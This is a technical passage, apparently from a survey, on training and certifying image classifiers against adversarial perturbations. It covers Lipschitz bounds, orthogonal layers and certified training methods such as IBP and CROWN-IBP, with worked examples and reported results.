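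The undecided images could in principle have many adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. But a second network with the same architecture, trained with the first as its teacher and a loss that includes interval bounds, reached 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.7%, less than three percentage points below its teacher's. So the architecture can represent a classifier that is nearly as robust under attack and whose robustness is mostly provable, but adversarial training did not produce one.

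A network that withstands attacks better can still be certified on fewer images. At the same ε, Xiao and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network without the stability penalty withstood PGD on 51.6% of the images, and the 2018 solver certified 45.5%. De Palma's network withstands a stronger attack on 73.3%, but a much better verifier, given five times as long per image, certifies only 1.2%. Xiao and colleagues had also removed the small network's smallest weights and rarely switching ReLUs, so the networks differ in more than size.

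## Controlling the norm of every layer

Adversarial training puts no direct limit on the weights, and even long searches could certify few of the larger networks it produced. Layer-wise norm regularisation keeps the operator norm of every weight matrix small, and the product of these norms limits how far the output can move when the input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, describes certificates that take a single forward pass to compute.

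But a certificate also needs a large margin, and shrinking the weights reduces the margin, so whether norm control makes a network provably robust depends on how training balances small norms against large margins.

### From layer norms to a certified radius

The bound follows from the earlier formula for the Jacobian of a network with three weight matrices, J = W₃Φ₂W₂Φ₁W₁. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and each diagonal matrix Φ has norm at most 1 because its entries are 0 or 1. Hence, at every input x,

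σ(J(x)) ≤ σ(W₃) σ(W₂) σ(W₁).

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) derives the bound this way for any number of layers. The right-hand side does not depend on x, so it is a global Lipschitz constant L for the logits.

To obtain a certificate, write the margin as the inner product of the logits with a vector that has +1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2. A perturbation δ moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖₂, so it changes the margin by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The prediction therefore cannot change within a 2-norm distance of

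(smallest margin) / (√2·L).

The factor √2 disappears if the network outputs the margin directly, as the two-neuron network does. Its margin is 1 and L = 2, so the certified radius is 0.5, which is exact.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same kind of radius for general p-norms, with the factor √2 replaced by 2^(1−1/p), which is 2 for the ∞-norm. Multiplying the layers' (∞,∞)-norms could therefore certify against ∞-norm perturbations, but the (∞,∞)-norm of a d × d matrix can be √d times its spectral norm, and the product may grow by this factor at every layer.

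Converting the finished 2-norm certificate divides the certified radius by √d only once. On CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, a common 2-norm radius of 36/255 covers changes of only 0.65/255 per pixel value. Covering 8/255 in the ∞-norm would require a 2-norm radius of 1.74, about twelve times as large. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, √d is 388, and a 2-norm radius of 1 covers changes of 0.66/255 per pixel value.

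### Why the product is loose

The two-neuron network is a favourable case because its first weight matrix stretches every direction equally. Suppose instead that one layer has a diagonal weight matrix with entries 2 and ½, and the next has one with entries ½ and 2. Without a ReLU between them, the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. After ten such pairs, the Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the product exceeds a million.

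For two linear layers, the product of their norms is exact only if the first layer's largest output points in the direction that the second layer stretches most. ReLUs add another source of error because the bound treats every neuron as on, even though neurons that are off output zero.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, developed a tighter bound, known as LipLT, that uses the fact that activations never decrease as well as their limited slope. The gain is easy to see for two layers. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network splits into a linear part, ½W₂W₁x, and a part that contains the absolute values. Bounding each part separately gives

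L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

The first term retains any cancellation between the layers, so the bound never exceeds the product of the layer norms. For the two diagonal layers with a ReLU between them, it is 2.5 instead of 4. For the two-neuron network in the ∞-norm, W₂W₁ is (0, 2), so the bound is ½·2 + ½·4 = 3. At ε = 0.3, the certificate rises from −0.2 to 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1, which proves robustness.

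### Penalising and capping the norms

Yoshida and Miyato add the squared layer norms to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ σ(Wₖ)².

Let u and v be the dominant left and right singular vectors of W, so that σ = uᵀWv. Because u and v maximise this expression, a small change dW alters σ by uᵀ(dW)v to first order. The gradient of σ²/2 with respect to W is therefore σuvᵀ, and the power method computes σ, u and v. The weights change little between updates, so Yoshida and Miyato reuse the previous v and run only one round of the power method per update. That round covers the whole batch, whereas the data-dependent penalty needs several rounds for each training point.

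For the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, the gradient of the spectral penalty is 2λ in the top-left entry and 0 elsewhere. Weight decay would shrink both diagonal entries. Yoshida and Miyato prefer the spectral penalty because shrinking every direction may discard useful information about the input.

Yoshida and Miyato aimed to improve accuracy on unperturbed test images. For a VGG network, a standard convolutional architecture, on CIFAR-10, their penalty on layer norms raised accuracy from 89.8% to 90.4% with batches of 64 images and from 85.8% to 88.5% with batches of 4,096. One-step adversarial training gave 88.4% and 87.0% at the same batch sizes. They argue that adversarial training limits sensitivity only around the training data, while small layer norms limit it everywhere. Small layer norms do bound sensitivity everywhere, but higher accuracy on unperturbed images does not show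 that the bound is small enough to certify robustness.

For convolutional layers, Yoshida and Miyato arranged the kernel's entries as a matrix, with one row per output channel, and took the norm of that matrix, which can be smaller than the norm of the convolution. For example, the kernel (1, 1), which adds neighbouring values, has norm √2 when written as a row, but it doubles a constant signal, so the convolution has norm 2 (ignoring the edges). With a 3 × 3 kernel, the convolution's norm can be three times the matrix's norm. The matrix's norm may still work as a regulariser, but a certificate based on it could be false.

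Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, instead ran the power method with the convolution itself and its transpose, using the layer's actual stride and padding. The power method approaches the norm from below, so a certificate also requires enough iterations to make the remaining error negligible.

Farnia and colleagues replaced the penalty with a cap. After each update, they used

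W / max(1, σ(W)/β)

as the weight matrix, which leaves it unchanged if its norm is below β and rescales it to β otherwise. This is a variant of spectral normalisation, which Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stabilise the training of image generators. The original method fixes the norm of each matrix instead of capping it. Farnia and colleagues found that the cap made supervised training faster. They also found that the original method did not properly control the norms of convolutional layers and led to worse accuracy on test data.

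### Does norm control make a network robust?

Two sets of experiments seem to disagree. Roth and colleagues found that the layer-wise penalty barely improved accuracy under attack when tuned to roughly match the clean accuracy of adversarial training. Farnia and colleagues found that spectral normalisation improved test performance in almost all of their experiments, often by a wide margin.

Roth and colleagues added the penalty to ordinary training to test whether it could replace adversarial training. Farnia and colleagues kept adversarial training and also capped the norms. For each network, they chose β from four to six values using 500 validation images.

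The cap mainly reduced overfitting. On CIFAR-10, an AlexNet (an early convolutional architecture) trained with one-step attacks correctly classified 98% of the training images under those attacks, but only 54% of the test images. With the cap, the figures were 93% and 63%, so the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 44 to 30 percentage points. For multi-step attacks, test accuracy rose by 11 points. The capped networks were also much harder to fit to random labels, which supports the view that the cap limits how much a network can memorise.

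Farnia and colleagues' results without adversarial training are closer to those of Roth and colleagues. The cap alone made AlexNet somewhat more robust to attack, but adversarial training alone helped more. The two papers still differ on how much norm control helps by itself, which may reflect their different architectures, tuning and ways of controlling the norms. Only Farnia and colleagues have evidence on the value of adding norm control to adversarial training.

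They also give a theoretical reason for the improvement. For ordinary training, their bound on the difference between training and test error increases with

Π σ(Wₖ)² · Σ ‖Wₖ‖_F² / σ(Wₖ)²,

the squared product of the layer norms times a sum that measures how many directions each layer uses. Their bounds for attacked inputs contain further factors that also increase with the layer norms. Capping the norms tightened the bounds by a factor of about 100 for ordinary training and 100,000 for adversarial training with one-step or multi-step attacks. The theorems for attacked inputs assume smooth activations and a loss gradient that never becomes too small. They also concern the average error under a particular attack, so they guarantee nothing about an individual image.

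Neither experiment measured certified accuracy. Capping every layer's norm at β bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by β raised to the number of layers, if the computed norms are accurate. But a β chosen for accuracy under attack may be too large, relative to the margins, to certify a useful radius.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Halving the weights and biases of a network's last layer halves both the Lipschitz bound and every margin, so the certified radius stays the same. A norm penalty can therefore decrease without improving the certificate. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this because it falls as margins grow, but the balance depends on λ, and no term in the objective compares the margin with the Lipschitz bound at a chosen ε.

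Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed in 2018, makes that comparison. It adds √2·εL to every rival logit before computing the cross-entropy, which gives

log(1 + Σ exp(−(mᵢ − √2·εL))).

Each expression mᵢ − √2·εL is a proven lower bound on a margin over the whole ball. The resulting loss is the certified loss from the first section, with a Lipschitz bound in place of IBP. Its gradient reaches every weight matrix through both the margins and L.

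Lipschitz-margin training turns norm regularisation into certified training by including the certificate itself in the training objective, whereas Yoshida and Miyato's penalty uses only quantities from which a certificate is computed. For instance, with one rival class, a margin of 2, L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the certified margin is 1.29 and the Lipschitz-margin loss is 0.24. Halving the last layer lowers the norm penalty, but it reduces the certified margin to 0.65 and raises the Lipschitz-margin loss to 0.42.

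GloRo networks, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, add a logit equal to the highest value that any rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, according to the Lipschitz bound. The prediction is certified if its logit exceeds the added one, which training treats as another wrong class. A later loss, EMMA, instead adjusts all the wrong logits by amounts that change during training.

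A loose bound now affects training directly. If L is several times the true Lipschitz constant, √2·εL overstates what an attacker can do, and training penalises slope that the function does not have. Fazlyab and colleagues give this as a reason for using their tighter, differentiable bound in a loss that enlarges the margins. They report results competitive with or better than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

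### Orthogonal layers

Fixing the Lipschitz constant also prevents training from trading the margin against it. If the architecture gives every layer a norm of at most 1, then L = 1 and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Any loss that increases the smallest margin at a data point then also increases its certified radius, so training with ordinary cross-entropy improves the certificate without a separate penalty. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the product of layer constants becomes a meaningful certificate in such networks.

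A global Lipschitz constraint does not rule out any decision boundary between two classes. Given any boundary, let the margin be the distance to it, counted as negative on the wrong side. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, gives the same predictions as the original classifier, and equals the exact robust radius wherever the prediction is correct. Roth and colleagues questioned global bounds for the reason Hein and Andriushchenko gave, that sharp transitions between classes dominate an ideal classifier's Lipschitz constant, but a robust classifier need not have such transitions. The difficulty is to build and train a network of practical size that comes close to this distance function.

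For the bound to be tight, the layers must preserve slope as well as limit it. If a layer has norm 1 but shrinks most directions, the true slope can be much smaller than the bound. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies ‖Wx‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ for every x, so all its singular values are 1. It stretches every direction equally, so the bound does not become loose through misalignment with the next layer. A ReLU would still discard the signal from inactive neurons, so Lipschitz networks often use MaxMin instead, which takes the neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. Its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, so it also preserves length.

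Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that, in experiments, several architectures end training with nearly orthogonal layers, even though they only require each layer to have Lipschitz constant at most 1 and may start far from orthogonal. This suggests that orthogonality matters for training.

An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, so most methods train an unconstrained matrix and compute an orthogonal one from it. In the table, V is unconstrained and A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

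| Method | Orthogonal matrix | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) | Requires a matrix inverse |
| SOC | exp(A) | Truncating the series can push the norm above 1 |
| LOT | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V | Slow iteration that can lose orthogonality |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | One layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix |

The numerical errors matter because a certificate that assumes L = 1 is invalid if a layer's norm exceeds 1. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the BRO layer, which is designed to avoid iterative approximation. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of V, so I − 2P reflects the input across the orthogonal complement of that space. Since P is symmetric and P² = P, (I − 2P)ᵀ(I − 2P) = I − 4P + 4P = I, so the layer preserves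 length. With V = (1, 1)ᵀ, for example, it maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, −x₁).

If V has few columns, the matrix to invert is small and the layer requires less time and memory. V must not be square, because P would then be the identity and the layer would only change the input's sign. Orthogonal kernels do not guarantee an orthogonal convolution, so Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and construct a reflection for each frequency.

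### Larger margins and larger networks

Even with a fixed Lipschitz constant, training must still produce large margins. With one rival class, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin m is −1/(1 + eᵐ), which is only about −0.05 at m = 3. Cross-entropy therefore does little to enlarge the margins of images that the network already classifies well, even though larger margins would increase their certified radii.

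One remedy, certificate regularisation, subtracts γ·max(m, 0) from the loss, where m is the smallest margin. Lai and colleagues found that the gradient of this term jumps when an image changes from misclassified to correctly classified, and that it can dominate the gradient of the cross-entropy. They also prove that limited model complexity imposes a lower bound on the margin loss, which suggests that a Lipschitz network cannot give every training image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss gradually reduces the incentive to enlarge a margin as it grows, so that training enlarges the margins of most images instead of concentrating on a few.

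Lai and colleagues combined this loss with BRO layers in BRONet and reported the best certified robustness among comparable methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. LipNeXt then outperformed earlier Lipschitz networks on the same four data sets. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points at a 2-norm radius of 1.

Much of LipNeXt's contribution is a way to train larger networks. Hu and colleagues note that most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and that adding more soon stopped helping. On ImageNet, LipNeXt models have one to two billion parameters, and their results kept improving with size.

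LipNeXt updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weights stay orthogonal. Because large networks train with small steps, a few terms of the exponential series are usually accurate enough. For the smallest updates, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2. The approximation errors accumulate, so at the end of each epoch it replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

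LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with circular padding, preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. They therefore shift some channels by one position in each direction and use the orthogonal matrices to mix channels.

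These improvements concern 2-norm certificates. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over random noise, as the leading methods for that threat model. The architectures also remain restricted. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, so LipNeXt uses other features of transformers but not attention.

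### Keeping the bound during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a Lipschitz network for a new task can break its guarantee. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable low-rank matrix B. If W is orthogonal, σ(W + B) can be as large as 1 + σ(B). Increasing the norm by 0.1 in each of 20 layers would multiply the Lipschitz bound by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and divide the certified radius by the same factor unless the margins also grew.

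An orthogonal adapter avoids this, since multiplying W by another orthogonal matrix leaves its norm at 1. EigenOrbit, in a company notice in Business News This Week, describes adapters made of rotations that each mix two coordinates. A layer with 2,048 neurons needs 11,264 trainable angles instead of about 4.2 million weights. The company and dermatologists in Trieste used these adapters to fine-tune an ImageNet-trained BRONet to diagnose hair loss from magnified scalp images of 143 patients. The table gives the reported accuracies, with certified accuracy at two 2-norm radii.

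| Fine-tuning method | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal adapter | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| LoRA | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |
| All weights | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |

Fine-tuning all the weights gave slightly higher clean accuracy than the orthogonal adapter, but little more than half the adapter's certified accuracy at the smaller radius. The developer reported these figures from a small data set, and the notice lists patient-level validation as future work. If images of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets, the reported accuracies of all three methods could be higher than their accuracies on new patients.

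## Training a network by differentiating through its certificate

Lipschitz-margin training puts a global Lipschitz bound into the loss. Bounds from IBP or a linear relaxation, which only have to hold in the ball around one input, can take its place. If bᵢ is the certified lower bound on the margin against rival class i, certified training minimises

log(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ)).

The bounds are formulas in the weights, so automatic differentiation can compute how each bound changes with each weight. A training step then moves the weights in the direction

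Σ pᵢ∇bᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−bᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(−bⱼ)),

which gives most influence to the rivals with the lowest bounds. Adversarial training takes the same kind of step using the margins at the attacked input.

The two-neuron network shows how the steps differ. At ε = 0.2, the attack moves the input to (0.5, −0.2), where the margin is 0.6, while the IBP bound is 0.2. The table shows how fast this margin and the bound each rise as a first-layer weight increases.

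| First-layer weight | Value | Margin under attack | IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| First neuron, x₂ | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second neuron, x₁ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Second neuron, x₂ | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both gradients shrink the weights on x₂, which make the margin sensitive to the attack. The IBP gradient has an extra term of −0.2, or −ε, for each weight on x₁. The effects of those two weights cancel, so they don't help an attack, but they do loosen the interval bounds. Training on the certificate therefore adds a pull towards zero on these weights that adversarial training lacks.

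### The semidefinite bound as a penalty

In the first of their two 2018 papers, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on their semidefinite bound on the gradient. Write sⱼ for the slope of hidden neuron j, which the bound leaves free, and tᵢ for the direction in which input i moves. If W contains the first-layer weights and v the differences between two classes' output weights, the margin can fall by at most ε times

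max { tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s : 0 ≤ sⱼ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1 }.

This expression equals ¼yᵀMy, where the vector y contains 1, t and 2s − 1, and the matrix M depends only on the weights. The relaxation replaces yyᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix P whose diagonal entries are at most 1. The certificate is then

m(x) − (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩,

where ⟨M, P⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products.

Solving for P is far too slow for a training step. Duality avoids this. For any vector c with one entry for each of the D rows of M,

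⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ cᵢPᵢᵢ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0),

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all eigenvalues are negative. The inequality holds because the diagonal entries of P lie between 0 and 1 and so add up to at most D. Every c gives a valid bound, and the best c gives exactly the maximum over P. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore train c together with the weights.

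The gradient of an eigenvalue requires only its eigenvector, which the Lanczos algorithm, a relative of the power method, can find quickly. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but each training step picks one class at random and uses only the 9 pairs that include it. For MNIST and a network with 500 hidden neurons, each step computes nine eigenvectors of matrices with 1,285 rows. The bound does not depend on the image, so larger batches do not require more eigenvector computations.

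Raghunathan and colleagues add the bound to the classification loss as a penalty instead of subtracting it from each margin. This resembles a norm penalty, except that the penalty is part of a certificate. They give more weight to the pairs of classes that most often produce the lowest certified margin. The values of c at the end of training give a certificate almost as good as the one obtained by solving the semidefinite program. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the network misclassified 4.2% of clean images, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise this error rate above 35%.

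### The linear dual

Wong and Kolter built their loss on a linear relaxation that applies to deeper networks. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, note that for ReLU networks the relaxation gives the same certificate as Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN.

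The linear program for this relaxation has a dual problem, and every feasible solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Wong and Kolter choose one by formula, so they need no solver. With parallel lines, the result has a simple form. In the formula for the margin's gradient, replace the on-off value of each ReLU with 1 if the ReLU is on throughout the ball, 0 if it is off throughout, and u/(u − l) if it is unstable. Call the result g, and let k collect the terms from the biases. The bound is

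b = g·x + k − ε‖g‖* − Σ sⱼ|lⱼ| · max(−νⱼ, 0).

The sum runs over the unstable ReLUs, where sⱼ is the slope of ReLU j and νⱼ is the coefficient of its output in the margin. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, the slopes are 11/12 and g is (0, 11/6), so b = 1 − 0.55 − 0.09 ≈ 0.36. The certified loss is 0.53, compared with a worst-case loss of 0.51 and an IBP loss of 0.74.

The term ε‖g‖* resembles the data-dependent norm penalty, since g is a gradient with some of the ReLUs' on-off slopes replaced by values between 0 and 1. But these slopes come from bounds that hold over the whole ball, and the last term adds a penalty for unstable ReLUs. Together, these differences give a proven bound for every input in the ball, whereas the norm penalty is only local.

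These relaxations also require much more computation. The method needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every hidden neuron, and each pair of limits requires its own pass back to the input. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) states that the computation grows with the square of the network's depth. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) reports that the first version scaled to four layers, and that a later one used random projections to handle much larger networks.

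Training can fit a network to one certificate. Raghunathan and colleagues compared their network, trained on the semidefinite bound, with one of the same architecture that Wong and Kolter had trained on the linear bound. At ε = 0.1, the semidefinite bound showed that the error was at most 35% on Raghunathan's network and at most 93% on Wong and Kolter's. With the linear bound, these limits were 99% on Raghunathan's network and 26% on Wong and Kolter's.

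Liu and colleagues instead use linear bounds to measure distance. If the linear lower bound is positive at x but becomes negative within the ball, the usual certificate fails, but the bound still proves robustness up to the point where it reaches zero. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.6, the parallel lines give a margin of at least 0.50 + 1.42x₂. This bound falls to −0.35 within the ball but still certifies a radius of 0.50/1.42, or about 0.36. Liu and colleagues add a hinge-like penalty that encourages larger certified distances and, unlike MMR, can use distances that extend beyond the linear region around x.

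### Interval bounds and CROWN-IBP

IBP provides the cheapest loss, but the training is hard to start. Kaulen and colleagues describe how Gowal and colleagues stabilised it by increasing ε gradually from zero to its final value, over hundreds of passes through the data. Meanwhile, the loss shifts from clean to certified examples:

κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss,

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Later work shortened the schedule with batch normalisation, an initialisation suited to interval bounds, and an extra regulariser. Training at a larger ε than the one used for evaluation can also help.

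CROWN-IBP uses interval arithmetic for the limits on the hidden neurons and one backward pass of CROWN for the final margins. This makes the cost linear in the depth. Its loss uses a weighted average of two certified margins,

(1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound,

which is itself a valid lower bound. During the increase in ε, β usually falls from 1 to 0. Training thus starts with the tighter bound and ends with pure IBP. A variant called loss fusion saves more computation by bounding the loss directly, without first bounding the margin for every rival class.

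| Bound in the loss | Main work in each training step | Dependence on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite dual | Nine top eigenvectors for ten classes | One hidden layer only |
| Linear relaxation at every layer | Backward passes for all hidden limits | Quadratic |
| CROWN-IBP | Interval bounds and one backward pass | Linear |
| IBP | About two forward passes | Linear |

### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

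Interval bounds are loose on most networks, so IBP training can work only if it changes the weights enough to make them tighter. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this by comparing the IBP box around the outputs with the smallest possible box. For a network of linear layers without ReLUs, the two radii are

smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε, IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε,

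where ε stands for a vector with ε in every entry. Tightness, τ, is the first radius divided by the second, computed separately for each output. It is 1 if IBP is exact and close to 0 if IBP is very loose.

In a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues delete the neurons that are off at x and apply the same formula to the rest. This gives the exact ratio for a very small ball. They checked it against exact mixed-integer solutions on a three-layer MNIST network trained at ε = 0.05. The error was at most 0.5% up to ε = 0.05 and 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

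For the margin of the two-neuron network, the radii at x are 2ε and 4ε, so their ratio τ is 0.5. The equivalent one-neuron network has τ = 1, and adding the cancelling pair with output weights 10 and −10 lowers τ to 2/22, or about 0.09. The numerator of τ is the size of the gradient at x, which adversarial training and Jacobian penalties reduce. The denominator depends on how the weights produce that gradient, and IBP training reduces it directly.

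Mao and colleagues prove that two linear layers have τ = 1 only if, for every input and output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign. The two-neuron network violates this condition because, although the paths from x₂ have products +1 and +1, those from x₁ have products +1 and −1. If no weight is zero, the condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product free to choose, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. A zero weight removes the paths through it from the condition, which may be one reason why ℓ₁ penalties helped with certification.

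Random weights are far from meeting this condition. A sum of n terms with random signs typically grows with √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows with n. Tightness therefore falls as one over the square root of the width, and exponentially with depth. For two linear layers with 500 neurons between them, tightness is about 0.056. For seven layers of at least that width, it is at most 0.056³, so the IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide. This probably explains why training has to begin with a small ε. Rescaling the weights does not help because it changes both boxes equally.

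For linear networks, Mao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, lowering the part of the IBP loss due to the perturbation increases tightness. Experiments with ReLU networks show the same effect. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
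| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

After PGD training at 2/255, the IBP box is about 1,000 times too wide for small perturbations, while after IBP training it is only about 1.2 times too wide. However, clean accuracy is lower after IBP training than after PGD training, by 18 percentage points at 2/255 and 27 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues did not certify the PGD networks, so their comparison does not show how many of the certified images are due to IBP training. De Palma's later attempt to certify larger PGD-trained networks suggests that IBP training can account for almost all of them.

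High tightness does not always improve certified accuracy. On a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, the restrictions that IBP places on the weights reduced even certified accuracy for ε up to 0.005, but increased it from 0.01 upwards. When the training loss also includes attacks, more images can be certified at 2/255 despite much lower tightness, so a verifier stronger than IBP does not need nearly exact interval bounds. The restrictions may also be avoidable, since Mao and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable by IBP can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well, though the proof does not show that gradient descent can find such networks.

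Extra width helps more than extra depth. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept raising this accuracy, though by less and less. Widening usually raised certified accuracy on test images too, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255, but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

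### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with a tighter bound usually produces worse networks, even though a tighter bound stays closer to the worst-case loss and so should put fewer unnecessary restrictions on the weights. They trained convolutional networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness by certifying one ordinary MNIST network with each relaxation at many radii and taking the area under the curve of certified accuracy.

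| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP with β = 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Here hBox handles linear layers and stable ReLUs exactly but uses intervals for unstable ReLUs. IBP was also best in most of the other tests, though CROWN-IBP beat it by 0.7 percentage points on one network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

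The cause must lie partly in the optimisation. For any given weights, hBox can certify every image that IBP can, so the best weights for hBox certify at least as many images as the best for IBP, but gradient descent did not find them. Jovanović and colleagues propose that this is because some relaxations make the loss discontinuous and some make it change in a complicated way with the weights.

CROWN's bound is discontinuous because of how it sets the lower line for an unstable ReLU. The standard rule uses slope 1 if u > |l| and slope 0 otherwise. Consider ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1. For w from −1 to 0, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 1. For w just above 0, the slope is 1 and the bound is w. The bound falls from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0, although the function's true minimum is 1 on both sides. The gradient does not reflect this jump, so at w = 0.01 following it increases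 w slowly, even though a tiny decrease would raise the bound to 1.

CROWN-IBP has the same jumps because it uses CROWN for its final bounds. hBox jumps when a ReLU becomes stable and an exact formula replaces its interval. IBP and the bound of Wong and Kolter are continuous because their limits for stable and unstable ReLUs agree at the boundary between the two.

Wong and Kolter's bound is continuous but gives much worse results than IBP, so continuity alone does not explain the results. Jovanović and colleagues also point to what they call sensitivity. If all first-layer weights move along a line by an amount δ, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear functions of δ. The slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two such functions, and later layers add and multiply many of these ratios. For five weight layers with 100 neurons each, the upper limit on the degree of the resulting polynomials is about 5 billion.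 The actual degree may be lower, but such functions can have many poor local optima.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar explanation by measuring how smoothly the loss changes during training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, increasing ε to 8/255. Early in the schedule, Wong and Kolter's bound gave a lower loss than IBP (0.85 against 1.64), but the loss from Wong and Kolter's bound varied much more along the gradient direction. Its best test error was 73.9%, slightly worse than IBP's 73.2%. For CROWN-IBP with β = 1, the error was 75.8%.

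Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change in one step. The limit depends on g, the gradient of the linear bound with respect to the input, and on how quickly g changes with the weights. IBP amounts to enclosing each ReLU between two horizontal lines, so g is zero and the terms that involve it disappear. They then designed a variant of CROWN-IBP in which more of the lower lines have slope 0. This reduced the test error to 70.9%, which supports the idea that smoothness and tightness both matter. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a continuous loss and so cannot explain the results of hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP.

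The most direct evidence that jumps cause harm comes from an artificial test by Jovanović and colleagues. They widened IBP's intervals before every ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by a smaller amount that jumped as the interval limits changed. One fixed amount gave a certified accuracy of 73.4% on MNIST. The version with the fewest jumps was tighter and reached 78.3%, but certified accuracy fell to 68.0% with 100 times as many jumps and to 11.3% with 1,000 times as many. Always guessing the most common digit would score about 11.3%, so the last network had learned essentially nothing. The versions with jumps were roughly equally tight, so the jumps probably caused the drop.

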